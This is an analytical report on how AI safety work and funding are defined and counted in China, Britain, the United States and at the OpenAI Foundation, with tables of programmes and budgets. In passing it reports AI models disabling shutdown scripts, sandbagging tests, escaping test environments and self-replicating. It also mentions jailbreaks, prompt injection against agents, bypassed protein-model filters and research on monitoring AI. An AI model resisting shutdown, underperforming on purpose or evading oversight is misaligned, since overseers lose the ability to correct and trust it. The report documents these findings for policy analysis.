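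One of the five categories in that round, "AI-empowered safety/security capabilities", is AI for safety or overlap work. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* lists it beside the safety of models, platforms, applications and infrastructure. The category seems to cover how well AI agents carry out security work. A good result would show that an agent is useful to defenders, but would not be evidence that the agent is safe. CAICT gives the category its own name, so a careful reader can distinguish it from the other four, but a newspaper that reported only the number of companies with "AI safety" certificates would count all five categories together.

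Emergency plans have a similar gap. In September 2025 TC260 published guidelines that divide AI incidents into harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks. The guidelines place large-scale misinformation that threatens national security at the most serious of four levels. *AI Safety in China* says they do not mention loss of control, though it expects the reporting channels to be useful if such an incident happens.

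### Chinese work on frontier risks

A large part of official safety testing is therefore about censorship, and China Media Project warns Western researchers against assuming that China shares their idea of safety. The warning is fair for the launch tests, but it would not fit all Chinese work on AI safety, much of which is about the same frontier risks that worry researchers elsewhere.

The research was substantial by 2024. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), an earlier edition of a survey by Concordia AI, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers on frontier safety a month. A later study from Shanghai AI Lab tested 21 language models in situations where copying themselves might seem useful, such as when someone reduced their computing resources. More than half showed a tendency to replicate without control. A team from Peking University and several partners got around the filters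 of protein-design models in up to 70% of attempts, so the models could often recreate harmful proteins.

Concordia AI published the 2026 edition of the survey on 14 July, with a companion website. In May that year, its newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse of frontier models were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August, Concordia AI's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. In September, the newsletter reported that the CAC had flagged both loss of control and biological risks.

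Developers share some of this concern. Shanghai AI Lab, working with Concordia AI, requires tests for extreme-risk capabilities before release, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. The lab's director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs a working group on AI safety that TC260 set up in March 2026. At its first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

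Chinese scientists have also signed joint warnings with foreign scientists. In April 2026, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University met Yoshua Bengio and others in London. According to Tsinghua's account, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), they warned in a statement that groups with limited technical skill could have some state-level cyberattack methods within a year.

Government think tanks have been more cautious. In a 58-page report from November 2025, CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. It rated loss of control a "medium-low priority" because it judged the risk extremely severe but unlikely in the near term. The report didn't discuss biological, chemical or nuclear misuse. *AI Safety in China* found this surprising because CAICT's president had stressed those dangers in public.

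Confusion between using AI and controlling it doesn't explain that ranking. CAICT gave its reasons, which didn't include AI's success in fraud detection or network defence. The ranking is still open to disagreement, and CAICT's judgement of likelihood may have quickly become outdated. Ten months later, TC260 made preventing loss of control one of the five principles in Framework 3.0. It also described models that had disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately done worse on tests, and broken out of test environments into real systems.

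### Confusion, pairing or translation?

The best explanation of these texts is that they deliberately pair development with security. Article 3 of the Cybersecurity Law calls for planning development and security together, and Article 4 gives equal emphasis to cybersecurity and the spread of information technology. Article 20 fits this approach because it supports both computing power and oversight. The 2018 white paper already combined the two, with innovation as the "main line" and legal and ethical standards as a safeguard.

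CAICT explains why it pairs them. The foreword to its 2025 report describes AI development as a flywheel that needs a "safety core", and the report warns that unsolved safety problems are seriously holding back the benefits of AI. It also observes that governments have shifted their attention from broad risks towards those that affect industry. On this reasoning, hallucinations deserve attention partly because hospitals won't buy a model that invents diagnoses, while a danger that doesn't put off customers, such as a model's ability to help a terrorist, deserves less.

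Pairing development with security may also favour AI for safety. An AI product that defends networks counts as both, while testing a model for weapons knowledge counts only as security and may delay a launch. For example, Han Honggui, a computer science dean, warned about AI-driven cyberattacks in an essay for the Central Party School's newspaper, but *AI Safety in China* notes that his proposals centred on better AI defences, not on preventing misuse of the models. Such defences are overlap work because they use AI to manage a risk from AI. One essay can't show that officials or funders think the same way.

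The two goals don't always have equal weight. Framework 3.0 promises to give equal weight to development and security, but calls innovation the "first priority" in the same sentence. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, the law professor Zhang Linghan said that Chinese rules don't require regular red-teaming of frontier models and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and quick reports to the government. So a developer must test its chatbot's answers on national unity, but has no comparable duty to test regularly whether its most capable model could escape control.

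Translation has a smaller effect. It explains why one framework has "safety" in its official title but "security" in a newspaper, and why one summary of Article 20 omits its mention of oversight. Actual confusion explains even less, mainly a few misplaced examples in CAICT's reports.

Chinese officials paid more attention to loss of control between 2024 and 2026 while still using the word *anquan* and the slogan about development and security, so neither the word nor the slogan can be enough to keep frontier risks off the agenda. Spending is harder to judge because Article 20 doesn't set a budget for research, oversight or cyber defence.

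## Britain's AI Safety Institute and its change of name

Unlike China's Article 20, Britain's institute for testing AI has a budget, a staff and a list of publications, which make it easier to check whether its work changed along with its name. The government created the AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI.

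### What the government announced

The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications". Its examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would gain a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office (the interior ministry), and would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess frontier AI.

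Kyle also said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and in a statement to Parliament he described its priorities as the ones the team had "always focused on" (Kyle, 2025). This is mostly right. The institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), included plans to test for misuse and loss of control. But it also included plans to test AI's effects on society, and ministers named bias as one of the institute's subjects when they launched it in 2023. Bias was no longer in the institute's official scope in 2025.

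The announcement left out loss of control, but Kyle included it ten days later in a letter to the MP who chaired the Commons science committee. He warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He added that his department would deal with bias through other programmes, such as its Fairness Innovation Challenge.

The old and new names both describe safety of AI under the two-question test, because every risk in the announcement and the letter comes from AI. The criminal misuse team's first stated subject was offenders who use AI to make images of child sexual abuse, and how to stop them. This work is also safety of AI, or overlap work if the team builds AI tools to do it, although the team's name could suggest that it helps the police use AI.

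The announcement does include some AI promotion. One of its three headline points is an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services. The agreement didn't change the institute's work, because a different body, the Sovereign AI unit, made it. But the institute tests Anthropic's models, among others, which is a good reason to announce the two relationships separately.

### What critics feared

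TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* interpreted the new name as a narrowing of the institute's remit, arguing that "safety" had also covered misinformation from chatbots and the effects of AI on society. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, objected to the removal of bias from the institute's work.

Both complaints are about which harms from AI the institute should study. A separate worry is that an institute for "security", partnered with the Home Office and a defence laboratory, would drift from testing models to building AI tools for police and soldiers. It would then be working on AI for safety rather than the safety of AI, and the new name would make the change hard to notice because catching criminals is also security work.

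### Grants and publications

When Kyle renamed the institute, it already had one grant scheme. It had announced £8.5 million for Systemic Safety Grants in May 2024 and opened applications for the first £4 million that October, with up to £200,000 for each project. "Systemic" means that researchers study the places where people use AI, such as banks and hospitals, as well as the model.

Soon after the renaming, the institute opened a £5 million Challenge Fund with the same limit per project. The UK government invited proposals on preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure, and said the research would also help adoption by raising public trust.

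The much larger Alignment Project followed later in 2025. It funds research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. It started with £15 million, according to Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*. The AI Security Institute reports that by the end of the first round the project had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams, an average of roughly £450,000. Each team can receive up to £1 million, five times the limit in the earlier schemes. The funders include Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and Canada's AI safety institute, so not all of the money is British public money.

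The AI Security Institute's main publication since the renaming is the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 frontier systems in areas including cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. The table classifies the report along with the institute's other main outputs and grants.

| Period | Output or grant scheme | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or with dangerous chemistry and biology | Safety of AI |
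| Before | Inspect, free software for testing models | Safety of AI |
| Before | Systemic Safety Grants (£8.5 million planned) | Safety of AI, with some overlap work possible |
| After | Challenge Fund (£5 million) | Safety of AI, with some overlap work possible |
| After | Alignment Project (over £27 million in round one) | Safety of AI |
| After | Frontier AI Trends Report | Safety of AI |
| After | Experiments on how chatbots persuade people | Safety of AI |
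| After | RealityTest, which checks whether a chatbot admits to being an AI when asked | Safety of AI |
| After | Comparison of open and closed models' hacking abilities | Safety of AI |
| After | Reports on whether people can still oversee AI systems | Safety of AI and overlap work |

None of these is AI for safety or AI promotion. The persuasion experiments and RealityTest also count against TechRadar's prediction, because both study how AI affects the people who talk to it and neither has much to do with cybersecurity. The prediction was right about bias, which doesn't appear in the table.

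The hacking comparison is directly about the risks of frontier models. According to the AI Security Institute, the best downloadable models now match closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

The reports on oversight are also about frontier model risks. In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Several properties that let people catch a misbehaving system are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Part of this research counts as overlap work because the usual method is to have one AI agent watch another (AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

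The institute would be unlikely to announce on its blog that it had helped the army build something, so its publications can show that testing continued but not that it did no defence work.

### Budget and staff

The institute grew after the renaming. It had over 30 technical staff in May 2024, and the AI Security Institute now reports more than 100, with funding of £66 million a year. The taskforce that preceded it started in 2023 with £100 million, which isn't directly comparable because it covered more than one year.

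In June 2025 the government set new budgets, including £2 billion for its plan to expand the use of AI. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that £240 million of this is for the institute. The £2 billion runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to Highways Magazine. If the institute's share covers the same four years, it comes to £60 million a year, slightly less than £66 million. This looks like a flat budget, and a small cut after inflation, while there were more models to test and they could do more.

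The Chancellor then added £120 million in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Together with the £240 million, that makes £360 million, a 50% increase, although the two sums may cover different periods.

The Treasury listed the £120 million under the heading "AI Security" with three other items:

- £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million is for surveillance and medical countermeasures
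- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in the software behind critical infrastructure and the wider economy
- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" that will use AI agents to defend British networks

The institute gets 29% of the £415 million total. Most of the rest goes to AI for safety, or to overlap work where the attackers use AI. The £65 million is for ordinary biosecurity unless the surveillance relies on AI. The list gives each item its own amount and description, but ministers and newspapers were less clear about the differences. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that the biosecurity laboratory would "ensure Britain leads the world in AI safety and security", although its job is to detect pathogens. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* described the plans, including the laboratory, as funding for AI safety.

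By the end of November, the government was reporting the separate amounts as a single figure. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives £500 million for "testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils". Someone who saw only this figure could easily overestimate the testing budget by a factor of four.

### Did money move to policing or defence?

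The available figures show no shift of money from testing frontier models to using AI for policing or defence. The institute's budget rose, and the new money for AI-powered cyber defence was additional. The Treasury might have given the institute more if it hadn't also funded the cyber projects, but nothing in the announcements suggests that officials saw those projects as a substitute for testing.

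Britain also had a strong reason to spend on cyber defence that was unrelated to the institute's change of name. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) transcribes a parliamentary hearing in which the prime minister said that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. He also said that a recent attack, which he suspected was AI-assisted, had hit the ministry that pays pensions and benefits.

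The institute could also have moved money from its weapons testers to its criminal misuse team, but the public budget papers don't show whether it did. The announcement in February 2025 gave no budget for the new team. The headings in a spending memorandum that DSIT sent to the UK Parliament are too broad to show what the institute spent on each kind of risk. One of them, "Science and Research", also covers £141 million for the satellite operator Eutelsat. Such a move would still be mostly within safety of AI, from frontier model risks to crimes that need only an ordinary image generator.

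Later reorganisation makes it harder to compile a consistent series of figures. Andy Burnham's government abolished DSIT in July 2026, and the AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office. Computer Weekly reports that when peers debated the change, Lionel Tarassenko worried that a new department would need a year to settle in, which he equated with three generations of frontier models. That kind of disruption may matter more for the institute's testing than a change of name.

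Ministers mention the two activities together when discussing defence. In March, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) answered a question about AI risks by citing both the government's support for "AI-enabled defence and security capabilities" and the institute's work. He named them separately, though, and the institute's published link with the defence laboratory concerns the safety of AI, specifically what advanced AI can do in science that could also be used for weapons.

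The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has a role that sounds similar to AISI's, and it did shift towards defence. In July 2025 Kyle proposed that it refocus on national security, defence and "sovereign capability". A member of the House of Lords later asked how the government would keep the new cyber-defence programme from affecting funding for other AI research. Lloyd (2025) answered for the government in *Alan Turing Institute*. The concern that defence will crowd out other research is better founded there than at AISI.

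### The limits on testing that stayed the same

Under both names, the institute has tested models only when companies let it. In May 2024 MPs praised its staff but called its lack of access to developers' future models a "major concern", according to Research Professional News. The institute has since tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which came up in a June 2026 Lords debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found in November that access still depends on companies' goodwill. The institute is not a regulator and can't demand a model before release. No law lets the government halt a release if the institute and the company disagree about the danger.

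The committee recommends changing the law on these and other points. A legal right of access would probably do more to address frontier model risks than restoring "safety" to the institute's name.

The institute also seems to have kept the government's attention under its new name. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to Prime Minister Burnham that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, though it called this highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the letter also described "significant limitations" in current safety methods. Burnham published the letter the next day and promised to seek an international agreement on AI safety when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

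He proposed four "guardrails" for that agreement. Three are about control, openness and independent checks. The fourth is that the public can be confident AI is a force for good, "built for science and medicine" and kept from bad actors. Keeping AI from bad actors reduces the risks of AI, but building it for medicine is a way of using it. The same promise appears in the company pledges, and here it is again listed as a way to keep AI safe.

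### The American institute's new name

The United States made a bigger change in June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed NIST's US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He dropped "safety" without substituting a similar word. He also told the centre to guard American companies against burdensome regulation abroad, which is AI promotion.

CAISI nevertheless kept testing models. In 2025 it found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them. That September it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on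 that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in the material they were working with.

Those results concern the safety of AI, but CAISI also compared the models' prices and general performance, where the American models did better. These comparisons are useful to a company choosing a supplier but don't show whether a model is dangerous. A count of CAISI's "evaluations" would therefore mix safety of AI with promotion of American AI. The British institute's published tests don't mix the two.

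No law establishes either institute, though that may change for the American one. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill became law, a commerce secretary would find it harder to close the centre or change its purpose.

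## How United States research programmes for AI safety are counted

The US government spends money on AI safety through CAISI, but its science and defence agencies also fund research. Official tables of federal AI spending have no line for safety, so any total depends on which programmes are included. For three programmes that began in 2023, the total is about $182 million if everything linked to safety, security or trust counts, $11 million if only the safety of AI counts, and about $2 million if only work on models like ChatGPT counts.

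### What the programmes asked researchers to do

| Programme | Amount | Dates | Task | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (National Science Foundation) | $20 million planned; $10.9 million in first-round awards | Deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024 | Show that a system with machine learning in it meets a precise safety standard | Safety of AI |
| AI Cyber Challenge (DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency) | $30.9 million in prizes | 2023 to 2025 | Build an AI system that finds and repairs software flaws | Mainly overlap work |
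| Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, or GARD (DARPA) | No separate figure in the federal tables | 2019 to about 2024 | Defend AI systems against inputs that attackers design to fool them | Safety of AI |
| Assured Autonomy (DARPA) | No separate figure in the federal tables | Ended in about 2024 | Produce evidence that autonomous systems behave safely | Safety of AI |
| Safety strategy in the national AI research plan | No spending figure | Plan updated in 2019 and 2023 | None, because it only guides agencies | Safety of AI |

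The National Science Foundation (NSF) call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), required applicants to state in plain English what safety meant for their system, list the conditions under which it would hold, and test whether it did. Grants went up to $1.5 million, and applicants seeking more than $800,000 had to run experiments on an actual system.

The call also ruled out projects that would make a system safer mainly by improving its ordinary performance, such as its accuracy. This rule guards well against safetywashing, and it also excludes most AI for safety. A team with a more accurate flood model, for example, couldn't have applied unless it also studied when and how the model fails.

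NSF (2023) announced the first awards on 31 October. All 11 projects are mainly about the safety of AI, but only two concern generative models. One, at Harvard, is to develop mathematical guarantees that systems like ChatGPT won't stray from their intended behaviour. In the other, a team from UCLA and the University of Illinois is working on ways to check and enforce safety limits on AI that generates sequences. Most of the remaining projects, as NSF describes them, deal with robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The University of Virginia, for example, is testing self-driving software against rare but realistic situations that could cause a crash.

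DARPA's competition instead rewarded AI systems for how well they could repair other software. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists' systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted flaws for 63 challenges. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11 of them. The average cost per task was about $152.

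DARPA named two threats in the announcement: malicious hackers in general and adversaries who "use AI to amplify their exploits". The competition therefore counts as AI for safety when the defence is against ordinary hackers, and as overlap work when it is against adversaries who use AI.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge* gives a total of $29.5 million in prize money, including $7 million for small businesses at the start. Seven semifinalists then got $2 million each, according to The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025), and the top three teams shared $8.5 million. After the final, DARPA and ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, added $1.4 million for teams applying their systems to real infrastructure.

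GARD paid for the work on attackers that NSF had excluded. Its cost is hard to find because the government reports it together with other programmes. The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) attributes a $32.8 million fall in DARPA's core AI budget to the end of five programmes, without giving a figure for each. The five include GARD, Assured Autonomy and Machine Common Sense, the last of which sounds like an attempt to make AI more capable.

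The national AI research plan has a strategy for the safety and security of AI systems. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, states that its accounts of AI spending align with the plan's strategies. But its tables divide spending by agency and technical field, so they don't show what agencies spent on the safety and security strategy.

### One calculation, three totals

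The calculation covers the two 2023 programmes with known amounts and seven AI research institutes that NSF and its partners announced the same year for $140 million. The institutes belong in a loose count because the White House listed them among its steps towards safe and responsible AI. Scientific Computing World's *NSF announces seven new national AI research institutes* lists trustworthy AI, cybersecurity, climate change and the human brain among their subjects.

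| Programme | Loose definition | Safety of AI alone | Frontier models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, first round | $10.9 million | $10.9 million | About $2.0 million |
| AI Cyber Challenge | $30.9 million | 0 | 0 |
| Seven AI research institutes | $140.0 million | 0 | 0 |
| Total | $181.8 million | $10.9 million | About $2.0 million |

The loose total is almost 17 times the total for safety of AI, and about 90 times the total for frontier models.

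NSF's announcement doesn't give the amount for each project, so the frontier figure assumes that the two projects on generative AI each got the average grant of about $1 million ($10.9 million divided by 11). Grants were capped at $1.5 million per project, so the two can't have received more than $3 million in total. Even this is a generous count, because a guarantee that a text generator keeps to its intended behaviour may have little to do with weapons or large cyberattacks.

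The figure for safety of AI is more likely to be too low than too high. The institutes cost an average of $20 million each, so if the work on trustworthy AI amounted to one whole institute, the figure would rise from $10.9 million to $30.9 million. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety, which includes overlap work, the AI Cyber Challenge's $30.9 million could also count. That would bring the figure to $61.8 million, or 34% of the loose total instead of 6%. NSF's second round, for which it planned another $10 million, and DARPA's assurance programmes would raise it further.

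The largest omission from the frontier column is probably in the nuclear weapons budget. According to the National Science and Technology Council, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) asked for an extra $30 million for fiscal year 2025 to start building computing systems for red-teaming a wide range of "state-of-the-art open source and industry AI systems". This work is safety of AI and seems to be aimed at frontier models. The request is 15 times the $2 million in the table.

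The table omits the funding NNSA wanted because it was only a request. A later supplement lists NNSA's core AI spending as $60 million in 2024 and an estimated $80 million in 2025. That $20 million increase is less than the $30 million NNSA wanted for red-teaming alone, and the tables don't show what the agency spent it on.

### Problems with the official records

A keyword search for "safety" would miss some federal research on controlling AI. The AI section of the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) never uses the word, although it covers research on making AI systems easier to interpret, control and steer. The section on robots repeatedly mentions "physical safety", so the search would instead return passages about people working alongside robots.

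The terms used for this research also change between administrations. In the Biden administration's 2024 supplement, the Department of Energy attributed part of an increase to "core research for trustworthy AI". The Trump administration's 2026 supplement lists similar subjects under "Security and resilience of AI systems". Someone searching both for "trustworthy AI" could therefore find a sharp fall in funding even if the research itself had not changed.

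NITRD sorts AI research by technical field, separating core AI, meaning research mainly about AI, from AI research within other fields, such as robotics or cybersecurity. Most large agencies report both kinds, but DARPA reports only core AI. The tables don't show whether DARPA files the AI Cyber Challenge under AI or cybersecurity. If it is filed under cybersecurity, the federal AI total excludes it. If it is filed under AI, its prizes are included in the same figure as GARD.

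Some budget lines mix purposes. In his 2025 budget, President Biden requested $65 million for the Commerce Department "to safeguard, regulate, and promote AI", the National Law Review reported. Only the first two are safety of AI, but a single figure covers all three. NSF's total AI spending for 2023, which GovCIO Media put at over $800 million, covers new AI technology, trustworthy AI, AI for social problems and training for workers. In the 2026 supplement, the focus area on security and resilience includes both making AI controllable and countering AI-driven cyber threats.

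A single project can also fall into more than one category. One of NSF's 11 safety awards went to Virginia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley, to design new AI systems for the power grid and stress-test them for rare events. The stress tests count as safety of AI. The design work could count as AI for safety if the new systems help prevent blackouts, or as AI promotion if they only make the grid cheaper to run. The award has no separate budget for each part, and the researchers might find it hard to write one.

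Programmes that predate large language models can clearly be safety of AI, but it is harder to decide whether they count as frontier work. DARPA announced GARD in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, so it can't have been designed for today's chatbots. But GARD studied inputs that fool AI systems, a problem that turned out to affect chatbots too. Qi and colleagues point out that people easily get around the safety training of language models, and that the filters on their inputs and outputs are open to the same kind of attack. Leaving GARD out of a count of frontier safety research would therefore omit relevant work, but including all of it would imply that DARPA foresaw this use, which it probably didn't.

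The same money can also be counted twice. ARPA-H committed $20 million to the AI Cyber Challenge for prizes and for getting the technology into use, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. Adding this to DARPA's prize total would count some of the prizes twice. Results can also overlap when budgets do not, because the ACTION AI Institute, one of the seven institutes, supplied the research behind one finalist's system. A list of achievements by programme could therefore credit that system to both NSF and DARPA.

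Some of the money is private. Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million to regrant through Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a quarter of the programme's planned $20 million. If it paid the same share of the first round's $10.9 million, the government paid about $8.2 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for using their models in the final of the cyber competition.

The problem is worse for defence, where analysts can't agree on what counts as AI, let alone AI safety. GovWin's *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* found requests of $20.9 billion for programmes "related to" AI and machine learning. That is 31 times the $676 million that the Pentagon's entries, including DARPA's, add up to in the official AI research tables for the same year. Equipment purchases explain little of the gap, because $19.8 billion of GovWin's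 total comes from the research and development account. More of the gap probably arises because a programme can be related to AI without being mainly about it.

### The proposed cuts for 2026

In its 2026 supplement, the National Science and Technology Council reports a large fall in federal spending on AI research of all kinds. The amounts are in millions of dollars, and the US fiscal year runs from October to September.

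| Fiscal year | Core AI | AI research within other fields | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, actual | 2,237 | 1,674 | 3,911 |
| 2025, estimate | 2,357 | 1,834 | 4,191 |
| 2026, president's request | 1,834 | 989 | 2,823 |

The total falls by 33% between 2025 and 2026. NSF would take the largest cut of the agencies that ran the programmes above, 42%, from $890 million to $517 million. DARPA's core AI budget would fall by 25%, from $324 million to $242 million, and NNSA's would rise slightly, to $82 million.

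But the 2026 figures are what President Trump requested in May 2025, and Congress sets the final amounts. According to the council, agencies tend to spend more on computing research than presidents request, because they receive and fund more good proposals than planned. Comparing a request with an estimate therefore exaggerates the cut. The Biden administration requested $3,316 million for 2025. The 2026 request is 15% lower than that, which is less than half the fall measured from the estimate. This comparison is also rough, since the two administrations may have counted slightly differently.

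Budget requests can also make the count too high. President Biden's last budget proposed doubling the core AI budget of NIST, which houses CAISI, from $41 million to $85 million in 2025. The later estimate for that year is $47 million, so a count of safety funding based on the request would have included a lot of money that never arrived.

Later supplements also revise the totals for past years. The 2024 supplement gives $3,013 million for AI research in fiscal 2024, including supplementary funds, and the 2026 supplement gives $3,911 million for the same year. The figures differ partly because the first is what Congress had enacted and the second is what agencies reported afterwards. The $898 million difference is about 80 times the $10.9 million for safety of AI, which could double or disappear without visibly affecting the totals.

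The programmes most clearly about the safety of AI also ended before the proposed cuts, so they wouldn't appear on a list of cancelled research. NSF had planned Safe Learning-Enabled Systems for only two years, although grants from its second round could run until about 2028. DARPA's completed programmes were already gone from its 2025 request. Safety research can shrink because nobody replaces a programme when it finishes, and one would need to follow each programme and its successors by name to see this.

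### The Genesis Mission

President Trump's Genesis Mission is a useful test of whether officials present AI promotion as safety. In November 2025 he signed an order directing the Department of Energy and other science agencies to adopt AI. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) describes its purpose as speeding up research with AI and by sharing government data with universities and companies. In December, 24 companies signed agreements to support it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia.

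Long doesn't report any claim that the mission would reduce a danger, from AI or anything else. The mission is openly presented as AI promotion and falls outside even the loose definition. In 2023, by contrast, the White House listed the seven institutes among its safety steps.

The difference may be political. In 2023 the administration wanted to show that it was acting on safety, so it had a reason to put any respectable AI project on the list. By 2025 the administration wanted to show that America was winning, and a programme to spread AI needed no other justification. If so, how much AI promotion officials report as safety work depends partly on how popular safety is, and a loose count of safety programmes will rise and fall with that popularity.

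### The case for pooled programmes

Funders have a good reason to pay for several purposes through one programme, because the same methods often serve all of them. Federal News Network describes NSF's aim as applying safety principles from physical things, such as bridges and aeroplanes, to software. One such method is verification. A researcher writes down exactly what the system must never do, describes the conditions it will meet, then proves or tests that it stays within the limits under those conditions.

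Verification works in much the same way for a self-driving car as for an AI system that keeps a power grid stable. In both cases it is part of the safety of AI, but for the grid it also makes AI for safety trustworthy. If NSF had split its $20 million between a programme for dangerous AI and one for protective AI, both might have funded the same mathematics, or each might have left it to the other.

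This is also a reason not to dismiss the nine projects that aren't about generative models. The call was for methods that "go beyond specific problem instances". The University of Wisconsin's project studies how to detect data unlike anything in a system's training data. That would help a robot in an unfamiliar street, and might also help a chatbot detect a question it can't answer reliably.

It is less certain how much of this work applies to frontier models, because verification needs a precise limit. An engineer can specify that a car must keep two metres from a pedestrian, but nobody has defined as precisely which answers would help someone make a pathogen. NSF acknowledges in its call that checking every possible input may be impossible even for simpler systems, and allows evidence from realistic but pessimistic tests instead.

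Attackers are a bigger obstacle, because a failure that might happen by accident once in a million times can happen every time if an attacker knows how to trigger it, as Qi and colleagues explain. A one-in-a-million risk may be acceptable for a car on an ordinary road, but it is little reassurance for a model that can give instructions for a weapon, since a determined person will search for the one wording that works and can then share it. NSF's programme excluded attackers, so its methods may suit accidents with frontier models better than misuse.

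The argument for shared methods is a good reason to fund the work together, but not to report its funding as a single total. NSF required applicants to begin every project title with "SLES", which makes the programme's grants easy to find without searching for "safety". It could also have asked them to label each grant with the danger the project was meant to reduce, without changing the funding.

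## Spending on resilience against AI-enabled threats

Labelling grants by the danger they address, as NSF could have done, works less well for resilience because AI is often both the danger and the tool. A laboratory that tests sewage for engineered viruses may be guarding against someone who designed one with a chatbot, and it may use AI to interpret the results. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that holds about a quarter of OpenAI, made one of the largest pledges to fund this kind of work.

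### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that the Foundation would initially commit $25 billion to curing diseases and "technical solutions to AI resilience". It compared the resilience work to the cybersecurity that the internet needed to protect power grids, hospitals and banks.

The Foundation has the assets to pay. It held $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Almost all of that is shares in OpenAI or rights to them, so the charity that funds protection against AI gets richer when the company does well. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. By December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

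The table below sorts the main programmes with published amounts. The figures for Alzheimer's and jobs come from the newsletter *Sources*, and the figure for datasets comes from *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026). The last two rows come from the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) and the Rockefeller Foundation, the partner in the cities programme.

| Programme | Amount | Class |
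|---|---|---|
| AI for Alzheimer's research | $100 million | AI for safety |
| Jobs and Economic Futures | $250 million | Outside the four classes |
| AI Resilience | Over $130 million | Safety of AI, overlap work and some AI for safety |
| Public Data for Health | Over $125 million | Mainly AI for safety |
| Grants to 163 community non-profits exploring AI | $50 million | AI promotion |
| AI for city services | $50 million, with Rockefeller | AI promotion |

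Research on jobs is outside the four classes because AI may cause people to lose work without any malfunction, misuse or loss of control.

If the $1 billion in approved grants includes everything in the table, resilience got between 13% and 43% of that $1 billion. The lower figure counts only the $130 million. The upper figure assumes that resilience also got all the money the table doesn't account for.

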